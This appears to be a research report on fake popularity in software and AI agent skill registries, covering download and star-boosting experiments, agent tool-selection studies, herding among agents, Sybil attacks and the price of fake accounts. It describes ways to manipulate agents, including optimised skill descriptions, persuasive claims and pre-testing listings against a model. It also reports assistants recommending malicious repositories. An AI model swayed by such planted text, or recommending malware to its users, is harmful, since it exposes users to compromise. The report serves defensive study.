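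The researchers then followed each package's downloads, excluding downloads by known bots. The table gives the difference between the median boosted package and the median untouched one.

| Stars added (median) | Date | Untouched median | Difference in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 June | 84 | +8 | −26 to +42 |
| 69 | 21 June | 84 | +14 | −86 to +114 |
| 20 | 21 August | 119 | +28 | −28 to +84 |
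| 69 | 21 August | 119 | +7 | −93 to +107 |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the boosted repositories didn't attract more forks, bug reports or code contributions. But the intervals are wide, especially for the 25 packages with bought stars. By August, the interval for that group ranged from a loss of three-quarters of the downloads to a gain of 90%. The experiment therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it can't exclude a gain that an attacker would consider worth paying for.

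In the second, far larger experiment, Shen and Sood drew 50,000 packages at random from PyPI, kept the 23,916 with at least five downloads by people, and assigned 4,814 of them to the boosted group. In June 2023 a script downloaded each boosted package 100 times, raising the group's median from about 20 downloads to about 100. Over the following weeks, the median untouched package gained about 0.9 downloads a day, and the median boosted package gained 0.2 fewer a day.

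This result is precise for the typical package, so any benefit there is probably small. The estimate of the average effect is very imprecise because a few packages have enormous download totals. Shen and Sood calculate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 86,000 downloads per package, which is 83% of the overall mean. The test could easily have missed smaller average gains.

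An attacker might rely on rare successes that a median doesn't reflect. If fake downloads brought many new users to one package in fifty and did nothing for the others, the median would hardly change. Shen and Sood similarly point out that malicious software can cause a serious loss even if only one organisation adopts it, and that no practical experiment of this kind could detect so rare an event.

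They also list limits of the design. For ethical reasons they kept the boosts small and applied them once, whereas a commercial campaign can add thousands of stars and keep adding them. Their evidence covers Python packages in 2023, most of them little known. Some of the downloads they count may come from automated systems that build and test software, which don't react to popularity. They also classify downloads by Nexus and Artifactory, which companies use to keep internal copies of packages, as human. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download figures, mirrors can inflate the counts of less common packages especially. Automated downloads like these would tend to hide a real effect.

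A more basic problem with the larger experiment as a test of social proof is that most people who considered the 4,814 boosted packages probably never saw their download counts. PyPI does not display the counts, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, so a developer who wants them has to query a public dataset or visit another site. *PyPI Download Counts*, Stufft's announcement of their removal, gives as one reason that a high count doesn't mean a project is good.

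The extra downloads probably didn't move the packages up PyPI's search results either. In *Use cases for search functionality in PyPI*, an undated forum thread, a contributor to the search feature discusses a popularity measure that the site might add. If PyPI still lacked one in June 2023, the download experiment didn't change what most developers saw or the order in which they saw it. A null result would then be expected even if displayed download counts were highly persuasive. Of the two experiments, only the star experiment, which boosted 100 packages, changed a number that developers could easily see.

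### Display effects and rank effects

Shen and Sood believe that their small boost in stars acted almost entirely through the displayed count. It was too small to put a repository on GitHub's Trending page, and the people who gave the stars had few followers interested in the packages. In the attacks that brought in real users, the listing ranked high. The fake Solidity extension ranked four places above the real one, and Silverfort's test skill was first in its category on ClawHub before agents ran it. This suggests that fake popularity works mainly when it changes which listings people find.

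Research outside software gives this some support. In *The few-get-richer (2019)*, groups of roughly 100 people chose among pictures of cats and dogs. The dog pictures drew between 53% and 76% of the traffic when the options were ordered by popularity, and between 27% and 44% when the order was fixed. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence (2015)* uses simulations based on MusicLab, an experimental music site that showed visitors how often others had downloaded each song. In these simulations, a song's position in the list and its displayed download count both help it, and their benefits add up.

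In a survey reported in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages? (2022)*, npm users rated the importance of stars in choosing a package at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and also treated downloads as a sign of a good choice. But people don't always choose the way they say they do. Shen and Sood suggest that developers check software more carefully than people check songs, because a bad package can break their work. They cite an experiment on a social news site in which fake upvotes raised later ratings overall but had no such effect on posts about information technology.

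Three other differences could explain the conflict without any distinction between display and rank. The first is scale, since 69 stars may persuade fewer people than 54,000 downloads. The second is demand, since Shen and Sood boosted random packages, many of which few people would need, while the attackers imitated a tool that developers were already searching for. The third is selection, since security firms write about attacks that found victims, not about the thousands of starred repositories that nobody noticed. The Solidity case is also weak evidence for the rank explanation, because the fake seems to have gained its position mostly from a recent update.

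As on ClawHub, a fake count can affect rank differently on different pages of the same registry. JetBrains' marketplace for plugins to its code editors sorts one list purely by total downloads, but its search ranking starts from how well each plugin matches the query.

An experiment could separate the effect of search position from that of displayed popularity by varying the two independently. Shen and Sood propose publishing pairs of identical, harmless packages under different names and with different popularity figures. A registry could extend this design by randomly assigning one copy to fourth place and the other to eighth each time a volunteer searches, and separately randomizing which copy shows 50,000 downloads and which shows 500. It would then count how many volunteers install each copy.

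If the displayed number has no effect, the copy with the higher number should get half of the installs, since it would be in the better position half of the time. About 200 installs would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split in its favour. The same data would show how much the better position increases installs. Testing whether a high count matters more near the top of the list would take perhaps sixteen times as many installs, by the rule of thumb that Shen and Sood cite for such interactions.

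## Can fake popularity steer an AI agent's choice of tool?

Fake popularity can probably steer an agent, mainly by moving a listing up the search results. In experiments, agents often favour a listing because of its position, and they respond to review counts and claims that a product is popular. But most of these experiments used shopping sites or pairs of made-up tools. None gave an agent two skills that differed only in their download counts, so nobody knows how large the effect is on a skill registry.

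A tool's popularity can affect whether an agent receives it as a candidate and what score or count the agent sees next to it. Some of the downloads in that count come from other agents, so one agent's choice can influence the next agent's.

### Getting into the search results

Saha and colleagues tested how far an attacker can raise a skill's search ranking by changing only the text of SKILL.md. They took the top 20 ClawHub skills in each of five categories, such as email and travel, and added a short passage to each. The passage was about 1% of the length of an average SKILL.md, and a program had optimised it for the registry's search. When skills were scored only on closeness in meaning, the altered version outscored the original in 86% of cases. It ranked in the top ten of its category's 20 leading skills 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random ordering.

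The researchers then added popularity, using their ClawHub-style score. They gave the altered skill 579 downloads, the ClawHub average, and it beat the baseline in 74% of cases. An attacker would have to earn or fake those downloads.

A harder test used the 50 newest skills on ClawHub and an attacker with no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of comparisons at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the real skills had gained downloads by then.

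The ranking formula makes a drop like this plausible. The added text raised the similarity score by 16% on average. If a typical score was 0.4, the gain was about 0.06. A skill's first two downloads add about 0.09 (with natural logarithms). A new skill's first few downloads can therefore cancel the advantage of optimised text, and an attacker could regain that advantage by faking a few downloads. This is an inference from the formula. Saha and colleagues ran the test on a simulated score and did not fake any downloads on ClawHub.

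### Choosing between two similar listings

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) points out that an agent has to choose a skill by its name and description, because it reads the full text only after loading the skill. According to Silverfort, an OpenClaw agent searching ClawHub also considers the search score, which is partly based on downloads.

In their selection experiment, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two versions of the same skill, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed it was trustworthy or well maintained. Agents chose the version with the extra sentence in 77.6% of trials on average, with 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. All four chose it more than half the time.

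None of those sentences concerned popularity. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested popularity claims separately in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the main data came in. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, were given a request with two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders. The table shows how much each change raised a tool's share of the choices, in percentage points.

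| Change to one of the two listings | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is popular | +18 | +16 |
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Four kinds of praise together | +44 | +43 |
| A specification that could be checked | +28 | +40 |
| First place instead of second, identical text | +72 | +72 |

A vague statement that a tool is popular had a real but moderate effect, well below that of superlatives. Order had a far larger effect. The models chose the first of two identical listings about 86% of the time and the second about 14%, a gap of 72 points.

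Wang then ran the study once on three kinds of task that had been held back. The combined praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect. This run could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points, so it could easily have missed a popularity effect of the size in the table. Wang also calls the results provisional, because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the praise contained no factual claims.

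Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, such as a 5 MB cap for a 300 MB file, combined praise raised how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that lacked the required region or language, regardless of praise.

The effect also varies by model. In Wang's earlier exploratory trials, a popularity claim raised a tool's selection rate 11 to 21 points above an even split with DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, but only 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

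Experiments with near-identical options can make a weak influence look strong, since even a slight preference may decide every trial. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two matched products, such as headphones, after adding a sentence to one description. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with an uninformative extra sentence almost every time, but this preference disappeared when that product cost about 2% more.

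The 77.6% in the skill experiment may therefore reflect a strong pull or a weak one. A weak pull would achieve little against a clearly better rival, but it is enough when an attacker copies an established skill, because the copy and the original are otherwise tied.

### What a count is worth

Buecheler and colleagues measured the strength of popularity claims by raising the price of the product carrying the claim until the model chose it only half the time. To GPT-4o, a claim of more than 1,000 customers was worth 1.3% of the price. A claim to be the shop's best-seller, with more than 10,000 customers, was worth 13%, and a claim to be the number one best-seller, with 100,000 customers, was worth 21%. The same claims were worth 0.4%, 1.8% and 8% to Claude Sonnet.

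The wording grew stronger along with the number, so the jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers may have come from the word "best-selling". The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a fake count has to be large to help an attacker. It also used only six pairs of products in each category, and most of the models were old by October 2026.

The closest test of a count by itself is Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows, and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews. Because each of these varied independently, their effects can be separated. The researchers fitted a standard choice model, in which the chance that an agent picks product j is

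P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

U_j is the sum of the factors that make the product attractive, including β × ln(number of reviews), so doubling the reviews multiplies the odds of being chosen by 2^β. The estimates of β were 0.415 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.739 for GPT-4.1 and 0.501 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The second and fourth columns of this table follow from the published estimates, for a product that is otherwise equal to its seven rivals and so starts with a 12.5% chance of being chosen.

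| Model | Chance of being chosen after reviews double | Price rise that the doubling offsets | Multiple of reviews worth as much as the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 19% | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 37% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 17% | 2 |

All three models responded to the count, but for two of them a better position had a much larger effect than a doubled count. The figure of 19 for Claude Sonnet 4 is probably an extrapolation beyond the data, so it shows only that a very large increase would be needed. Fake downloads on a registry that ranks by downloads can improve both a tool's count and its position.

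A large number of reviews indicates popularity. Unlike a download count, it also makes an average rating more reliable, which gives a sensible shopper a reason to care about it.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with people who saw the same pairs of products. A higher rating made 14 of the models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The increase was 62 points for GPT-5. For people it was 5 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The human sample was only 30 participants, and the products in this comparison had their original ratings, so a better-rated product may also have been better in other ways. But the models and people saw the same products, and the gap between them is too large to dismiss.

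Cherep and colleagues also tested ten short product messages, including claims that an item was a best-seller or had more than 50,000 buyers. When prices and ratings were matched, the messages raised the rate at which GPT-5 chose a product by 53 points on average, compared with 12 for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Some of the messages were offers, such as a free second item, but "best seller" was among the three most effective. So a more capable model is not always harder to influence, at least when the message is the only difference between the options.

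Genuine popularity can be informative, so it may be reasonable for an agent to consider it. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical security problems in the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, while its detectors flagged up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub. Because this compares the top of one registry with the whole of another, the gap may reflect differences between the registries. But if popular skills are in fact safer, an agent that ignored popularity would lose a useful signal, even though attackers can exploit agents that use it by faking popularity.

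### Does first place always help?

The best position for a listing varied between experiments. Wang found that most models favoured the first of two neutral listings, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the shop page with a plain ranked list of data, much like a registry's reply to an agent, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. In trials by Cherep and colleagues, agents opened two product pages in turn, and most models favoured the one they saw second.

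Position also matters less when the agent has a better reason to choose a tool. In Wang's study, nano's preference for the first position disappeared whenever only one tool covered the region the user asked about. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) reports a similar result for five models choosing among similar MCP tools. A tool's declared inputs affected selection most, and an explicit requirement in the user's request could override the order of the list.

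An attacker who reaches first place will therefore do best with vague requests and close substitutes. With a precise request, first place helps less.

### Assistants that recommended malware

Attackers don't always need fake popularity to get an AI assistant to recommend their tool. Island tested whether AI assistants would find FakeGit's malicious repositories without being given a link. When asked for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, Gemini recommended a malicious repository first. ChatGPT listed the same one among three options and called it the best place to start. The repository had only five stars, so its popularity can hardly explain the choice. Its name matched the request, and there may have been few alternatives.

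Island also asked Claude Code for a free skill that writes cinematic prompts and for instructions to install it. Claude opened two repositories and recommended the harmless one, but presented the malicious one as a usable alternative and repeated its instructions, which were to download a program and click past any security warning. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the malicious repository, noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend it.

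Island gives neither the model versions nor the number of runs, so these trials show that such failures happen but not how often. The trials also ended with a recommendation, so a person would still have had to follow the instructions. An agent with permission to install software could have followed them itself.

### Herding among agents

In the studies so far, the experimenters supplied the counts and claims. On a registry, each download also raises the count, so an early lead can attract more downloads. Sociologists studied this process in people on the Music Lab site, where visitors chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. The researchers hid the download counts from some visitors and split the rest into eight "worlds", each with its own running totals. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

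In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with agents. They generated 48 new songs and ran 13 models separately, from small open models to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It looked at the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

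For every model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. Another eight worlds of 720 agents saw the counts with the titles in random order ("weak influence"), and eight more saw the titles sorted by count ("strong influence"). To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in an influenced world, p(i), with its share among the independent agents, q(i):

D = Σ_i p(i) × log( p(i) / q(i) )

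D is zero if the two sets of shares are the same, and grows as the influenced agents' choices move away from the independent agents' choices.

| Measure | People in Music Lab | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average D under weak influence | baseline | about 9 times as high |
| Average D under strong influence | baseline | about 4 times as high |
| Later choices moved back towards independent preferences | in 15 of 16 worlds | no consistent movement |

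The last row may matter most for a registry. Good songs tended to recover among people as more visitors made choices, but the agents' ranking moved towards independent preferences in some worlds and away from them in others, with an average change near zero under strong influence. A longer experiment might have shown a recovery.

The first agents' recommendations had a lasting effect. In all 13 models, under strong influence, a song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted its later popularity better than the independent agents' preferences did. The same was true of the first 30 people under strong influence, but not under weak influence.

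An attacker who controlled the first 30 identities in such a system might therefore decide much of what followed. But Hashemi and colleagues didn't plant any fake recommendations, and an attacker's favourite might lose popularity if later agents read its lyrics and disliked them.

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's herding and its score on a general ability test was −0.85. GPT-5 herded at close to the human level, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged from that level more than eight times as far. Hashemi and colleagues expect susceptibility on simple tasks like this one to keep falling as models improve. The correlation is the best evidence that the problem will shrink, but even the models that herded least did not reliably correct themselves.

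The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to choose exactly four. The researchers therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. Choosing songs is also a poor stand-in for choosing tools, because a tool either does the job or doesn't. An agent that installs a broken skill gets an error message, a signal it wouldn't get from choosing a bad song. A malicious skill that does its advertised job well also gives no such warning.

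### When many agents run the same model

People who search a registry have different habits and suspicions. Agents are more alike, since a few models power a large share of them. Suppose that 1,000 agents face a misleading listing, and each has a 20% chance of choosing it. If their errors are independent, about 200 will choose it, and the number will rarely be far from that. If they all err together, the average is still 200, but there is an 80% chance that no agent chooses the listing and a 20% chance that all of them do.

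Attackers can also test their listings before publishing them. Anyone can pay for access to the same model, set up a copy of the search results and revise the listing until the model picks it. The attacker would then publish only the version that works, so the 20% chance no longer describes the risk. Someone trying to deceive human developers has no copy of those developers to practise on. The attacker still has to guess how the agent is set up, because the surrounding instructions and the user's request also affect its choice.

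Real agents fall between the two extremes in this example. Claude Code gave different answers to the same request in Island's trials, so even copies of one model don't always make the same mistake. Choices vary more between models. When Allouah and colleagues showed three models the same fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. A registry whose users run many different models is harder to capture with a single listing.

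When an agent installs the top-ranked skill, ClawHub records a download from a real account or address and counts it like any other. A few hundred fake downloads could put a skill on top, and the downloads that followed would all be genuine, so removing the fake ones later would not remove the lead they produced. If two listings are otherwise equal and every agent takes the higher one, the leader gets all the new downloads and the gap keeps growing. The logarithm in ClawHub's formula slows this growth but does not reverse it.

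Such a loop can distort a ranking even if every rating is honest. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) builds on this mechanism in a simulation where honest reviewers give unbiased ratings but choose what to review based on the displayed ratings. A single malicious reviewer may therefore be able to redirect their attention.

No one has yet measured this loop on a skill registry. It would be weak if agents mostly install skills their users name, or if they search rarely and with precise requests. Human developers seem to contribute little to it, since Shen and Sood found no detectable rise in downloads after they boosted Python packages. If agents respond to counts as strongly as the shopping studies suggest, a registry that worked well enough for people could become much easier to manipulate as agents take over searching.

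Researchers could run the experiment proposed earlier with agents instead of volunteers, varying search position and download count independently. Thousands of trials on current models would cost little. Researchers could then let each choice update the count, as in the song experiment, and measure how many fake downloads it takes to change the outcome.

### Can agents check the code and the publisher?

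The best counterargument is that an agent doesn't need popularity as a shortcut. People rely on it because reading code is slow. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) cites research showing that developers judge the packages they depend on by reputation and don't review the code. An agent can read a whole skill in seconds, look up the publisher's history, and compare the name with those of similar projects, and it can do this for every installation. An agent that did this well would be safer than most people, and fake downloads would do little more than get an attacker's skill inspected.

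Claude's refusals in Island's trials show that agents can do this, though other agents' behavior in the same trials shows that they don't always. In the selection experiment by Saha and colleagues, agents could also open a skill's contents before choosing, but one sentence in the description still swayed them.

Evidence from ordinary programming is also discouraging. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to the packages that software projects depend on. Agents selected versions with publicly known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. The study put the net effect of all the changes on security at −98 for agents and +1,316 for people. These totals depend on how many changes each group made, but the agents' total is negative. Looking up a known vulnerability is also much easier than spotting a new malicious skill.

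Telling an agent to be careful has mixed results. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, their effect almost vanished. But a general warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models Wang tested. An instruction to ignore position also had little effect in experiments by Allouah and colleagues. Telling the agent specifically what the user wants may work better than a general caution, but the three studies differ too much to be sure.

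Making the check compulsory is safer. Silverfort built a tool that intercepts each installation and has the agent's own model review the skill first. It made the tool a plugin because a model may skip or ignore a check written as a skill. The plugin ensures that the check runs, but the quality of the review still depends on the model. If many agents use the same model for the review, an attacker can also test a malicious skill against that model beforehand, and a skill that gets past one agent may get past most of the others.

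## What does it cost to create fake users, and can the cost be raised?

A fake download made from a separate account breaks none of a registry's rules, so the price of accounts strongly affects whether an attack is worthwhile. Phone verification for a fake account costs only a few cents to a few dollars, and in one public rating system for AI agents, a fabricated rating costs about a quarter of a cent. A registry can make identities more expensive, but honest users bear part of the increase, and an attacker who earns enough from each victim will pay it.

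### Why a registry can limit fake identities

In 2002 Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether computers on an open network can tell that two strangers really are two, if no central authority vouches for anyone. In this model every computer can broadcast to all the others, but none has a direct physical link to another. The only direct way for two identities to prove they are distinct is to perform a task together that one computer could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

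- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants.
- If the tests don't all run at the same time, the attacker can pass one, reuse the same computer for the next, and create any number of identities.
- If a participant accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, attackers who control q identities can vouch for as many more as they like.
- If honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can win over separate groups of q participants under different names. With C honest participants, that gives the attacker C/q identities, rounded down.

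Such a network is therefore safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the number of users who must vouch for a new identity exceeds the number of attackers and faulty machines. Douceur argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

The operator of an agent registry is a central authority that decides who may open an account and which accounts count. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But someone has to make sure that each person gets only one certificate, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. Someone also has to find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. A registry can have stricter checks if it and its users are willing to accept the added expense and effort.

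Many registries rely on another organisation's checks instead. ClawHub relies on GitHub accounts for its publishers and on internet addresses for downloads without a login. Douceur warned that such checks can fail when someone else changes the system behind them, and gave the example of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. An IPv6 customer commonly receives a block of 2^64 addresses. If a registry treated each address as a separate identity, a single home connection could supply 20,000 fake downloads a day at no extra cost, so the registry has to count the whole block as one identity.

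### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

Cheap accounts also let an attacker discard a bad reputation. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this in a community of strangers. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators gain 1 each, and two cheaters gain nothing. If only one player cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions. After each round, new players replace a fraction α of the existing ones.

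If nobody can change names, the players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the last round, and cheating doesn't pay. If names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and return as a newcomer. Cooperation then lasts only if newcomers do worse than players with a good record. In the arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. The average gain per round falls from 1 to

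1 − α / (2 − α)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where a few players make mistakes or enjoy causing trouble.

Publishers on a registry are in a similar position. A publisher whose malicious skill is no longer listed can return under another name, so the registry has good reason to rank unknown publishers low and ignore stars from day-old accounts. Honest newcomers get the same treatment. This treatment creates demand for fake downloads, because a newcomer who buys a few hundred can rank higher without waiting.

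### What fake accounts and stars cost

Many online platforms send a code by text message to confirm that a new user has a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms. The table shows average prices by country for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

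| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* puts the typical price of verifying a fake account at around 50 cents. A finished account costs more because the buyer also needs an email address and an internet connection that the platform hasn't blocked. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. A buyer who had to pay for every failure at the first vendor would spend nearly five times the listed price per verified account.

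Phone numbers cost more in Japan and Australia because of SIM prices and photo-ID rules. But if a registry accepts numbers from every country, attackers can buy them from the cheapest one. The University of Cambridge found that the price of verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number, rose by an average of 15% and 12% before national elections, probably because buyers needed local numbers. It found no such link for Facebook, where an account from one country can be used in another. Users of a skill registry don't see each other's numbers either, so if one country made its SIM rules stricter, buyers would probably just switch to numbers from another.

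These prices are for GitHub and social media, not agent registries. GitHub is the closest guide because ClawHub's publishers need GitHub accounts. *How to Ruin All of Package Management* (2025) reports that 100 GitHub stars cost $8, and an investigation reposted by Saxena found prices as low as $0.06 per star. Sellers can charge so little because they reuse accounts across customers. Social media accounts are just as reusable, and €10 buys about 10,000 likes, or €0.001 each. GitHub accounts with a history of activity sell for up to $5,000.

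Legal penalties can raise the cost for some buyers. According to Saxena, a 2024 US rule against fake indicators of social influence carries a penalty of $53,088 per violation. The rule could deter a start-up that buys stars to impress investors, because the company has a reputation and money to lose, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is already stealing passwords.

### Agent ratings at a quarter of a cent

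ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three of these blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May, finding 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. The standard covers agents, not skills, and deliberately leaves Sybil resistance to services that others may build on top of it. The data are still useful because they show what happens when identities are almost free.

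The only built-in protection stops an agent's owner from rating their own agent. The rule applies to the owner's address, so the owner can get round it by rating from a new one. The median fee for a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. A new address also has to receive a little money before it can pay these fees.

One rating can be enough to change an agent's score completely. The standard's own summary function takes a plain average, and a rating can be any number up to 10^38 in size. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

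x = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would stop this trick but leave most agents easy to promote. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many extra ratings of 100 an agent would need to reach an average of 90. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one, and at least 68% of agents needed five or fewer. Using the median rating instead of the average would make extreme values harmless, but an attacker with enough addresses can still move the median.

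On Base, agents with traceable income had received a median of $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating. An attacker wouldn't gain all of that, because some customers would have come anyway. But the attack could be profitable even if a better score brought in only 1% of the income.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs of Sybil attacks that had already happened.

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
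|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

### Does a shared source of money prove coordination?

The percentages in this table depend on how Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers. A new blockchain address can't pay fees until someone sends it money, so they traced each reviewer to the first address that funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on back to the source. They treated reviewers with the same source as one suspected group, and merged groups on different blockchains if the same address appeared in both.

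This method can wrongly group strangers. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a few addresses, which would make them look like one group. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send money) as funders, but an exchange can pay from an ordinary address. They report no step that removes exchanges and no false-positive rate. Tracing the money back several steps makes the problem worse, because one exchange anywhere along the way can connect everyone it paid.

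Platforms that set up agents for their users could cause the same error. One of them, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform like this also pays its users' first fees, independent users will share a funder.

Some groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. These are almost certainly not 80 separate customers. The main test excludes smart contracts as funders, so it can also miss groups like this one.

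Coordinated ratings aren't always meant to promote an agent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 addresses with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there, and 73% of those gave a score of 70. Someone trying to make an agent look good would probably choose a higher score. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the score by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and raised it by a median of 11 on Ethereum. An automated testing service that used several addresses could produce the pattern on BNB Smart Chain. Its ratings would still be one opinion counted many times, so the average would be misleading even if nobody intended to deceive.

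The figures of 59% to 91% are therefore best read as the share of reviewers funded from a common source. The share under common control could be much lower, especially if exchanges funded many reviewers.

### When does an attack pay?

An attack with fake accounts is profitable if

E × v > n × p + F

The fake popularity causes E extra executions of the malicious skill, each worth an average of v to the attacker. The attacker needs n identities at a price of p each and has fixed costs F, such as the cost of writing the skill.

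Suppose an attacker buys 1,000 accounts at $0.50 each and spends another $100 on the skill. At one download per account per day, the accounts would take 20 days to match the 20,000 fake downloads in Silverfort's test. Suppose also that the attack leads to the 3,900 executions Silverfort recorded, none of which would have happened otherwise. The attack costs $600, so it is profitable if each execution is worth more than about $0.15. Raising that threshold to $50 through account prices alone would require each account to cost about $195, which few honest users would pay to star a skill.

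Executions are a poor measure of an attacker's gain, since stealing the same password twice gains a thief nothing. If the 3,900 executions came from only 130 machines, the attack would be profitable if each machine were worth more than about $4.60, and a price of $6.40 per account would raise that threshold to $50. That price is much more realistic, but some machines are worth far more than $50. The developer who installed the fake Solidity extension lost about $500,000. An attacker who expects one victim like that in every hundred attacks can afford to spend $5,000 on each attack, or $4.90 per account.

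The number of accounts an attacker needs matters as much as their price. Under ClawHub's daily limit, 30 accounts can give a new skill 300 downloads in ten days. If each account could only ever add one download per skill, the attacker would need 300 accounts, which would cost ten times as much. Honest users would hardly notice the change.

Attackers can also reuse accounts. If an attacker buys 1,000 accounts for $500 and uses them to promote ten skills, each skill costs $50 to promote. If the registry detects the first attack and bans the accounts, the attacker has to buy a new set for the next one. Good detection therefore raises the price of an attack even if the market price of accounts stays the same.

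### Ways to make identities more expensive

A registry can check the accounts whose downloads, installs or ratings it counts. These checks are separate from publisher verification, and they differ in who bears the cost.

| Check | Cost to the attacker | Cost to honest users | Privacy | People with many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Mostly delay | New accounts don't count at first | Needs little new data | Easy if the agents share an account |
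| Phone number | Cents to a few dollars per account | Small for most people | Links the account to a phone | One number can cover every agent |
| Organisation check | Company fees, or a stolen company identity | Paperwork, and individuals may not qualify | Reveals the employer or business | Suits companies |
| Deposit | The deposit times the chance of losing it | Money tied up, and some risk of wrongful loss | Payment may reveal identity | Expensive if each agent needs a deposit |
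| Proof of personhood | The price of borrowing a real person's identity | Time, and perhaps travel | Depends on the design | One vote per owner |

Age requirements are weak because an attacker can age a thousand accounts as quickly as one. They do slow down hurried campaigns and give moderators time to act. A history of real activity is harder to fake, as the high prices of established GitHub accounts suggest, but requiring one would exclude more newcomers.

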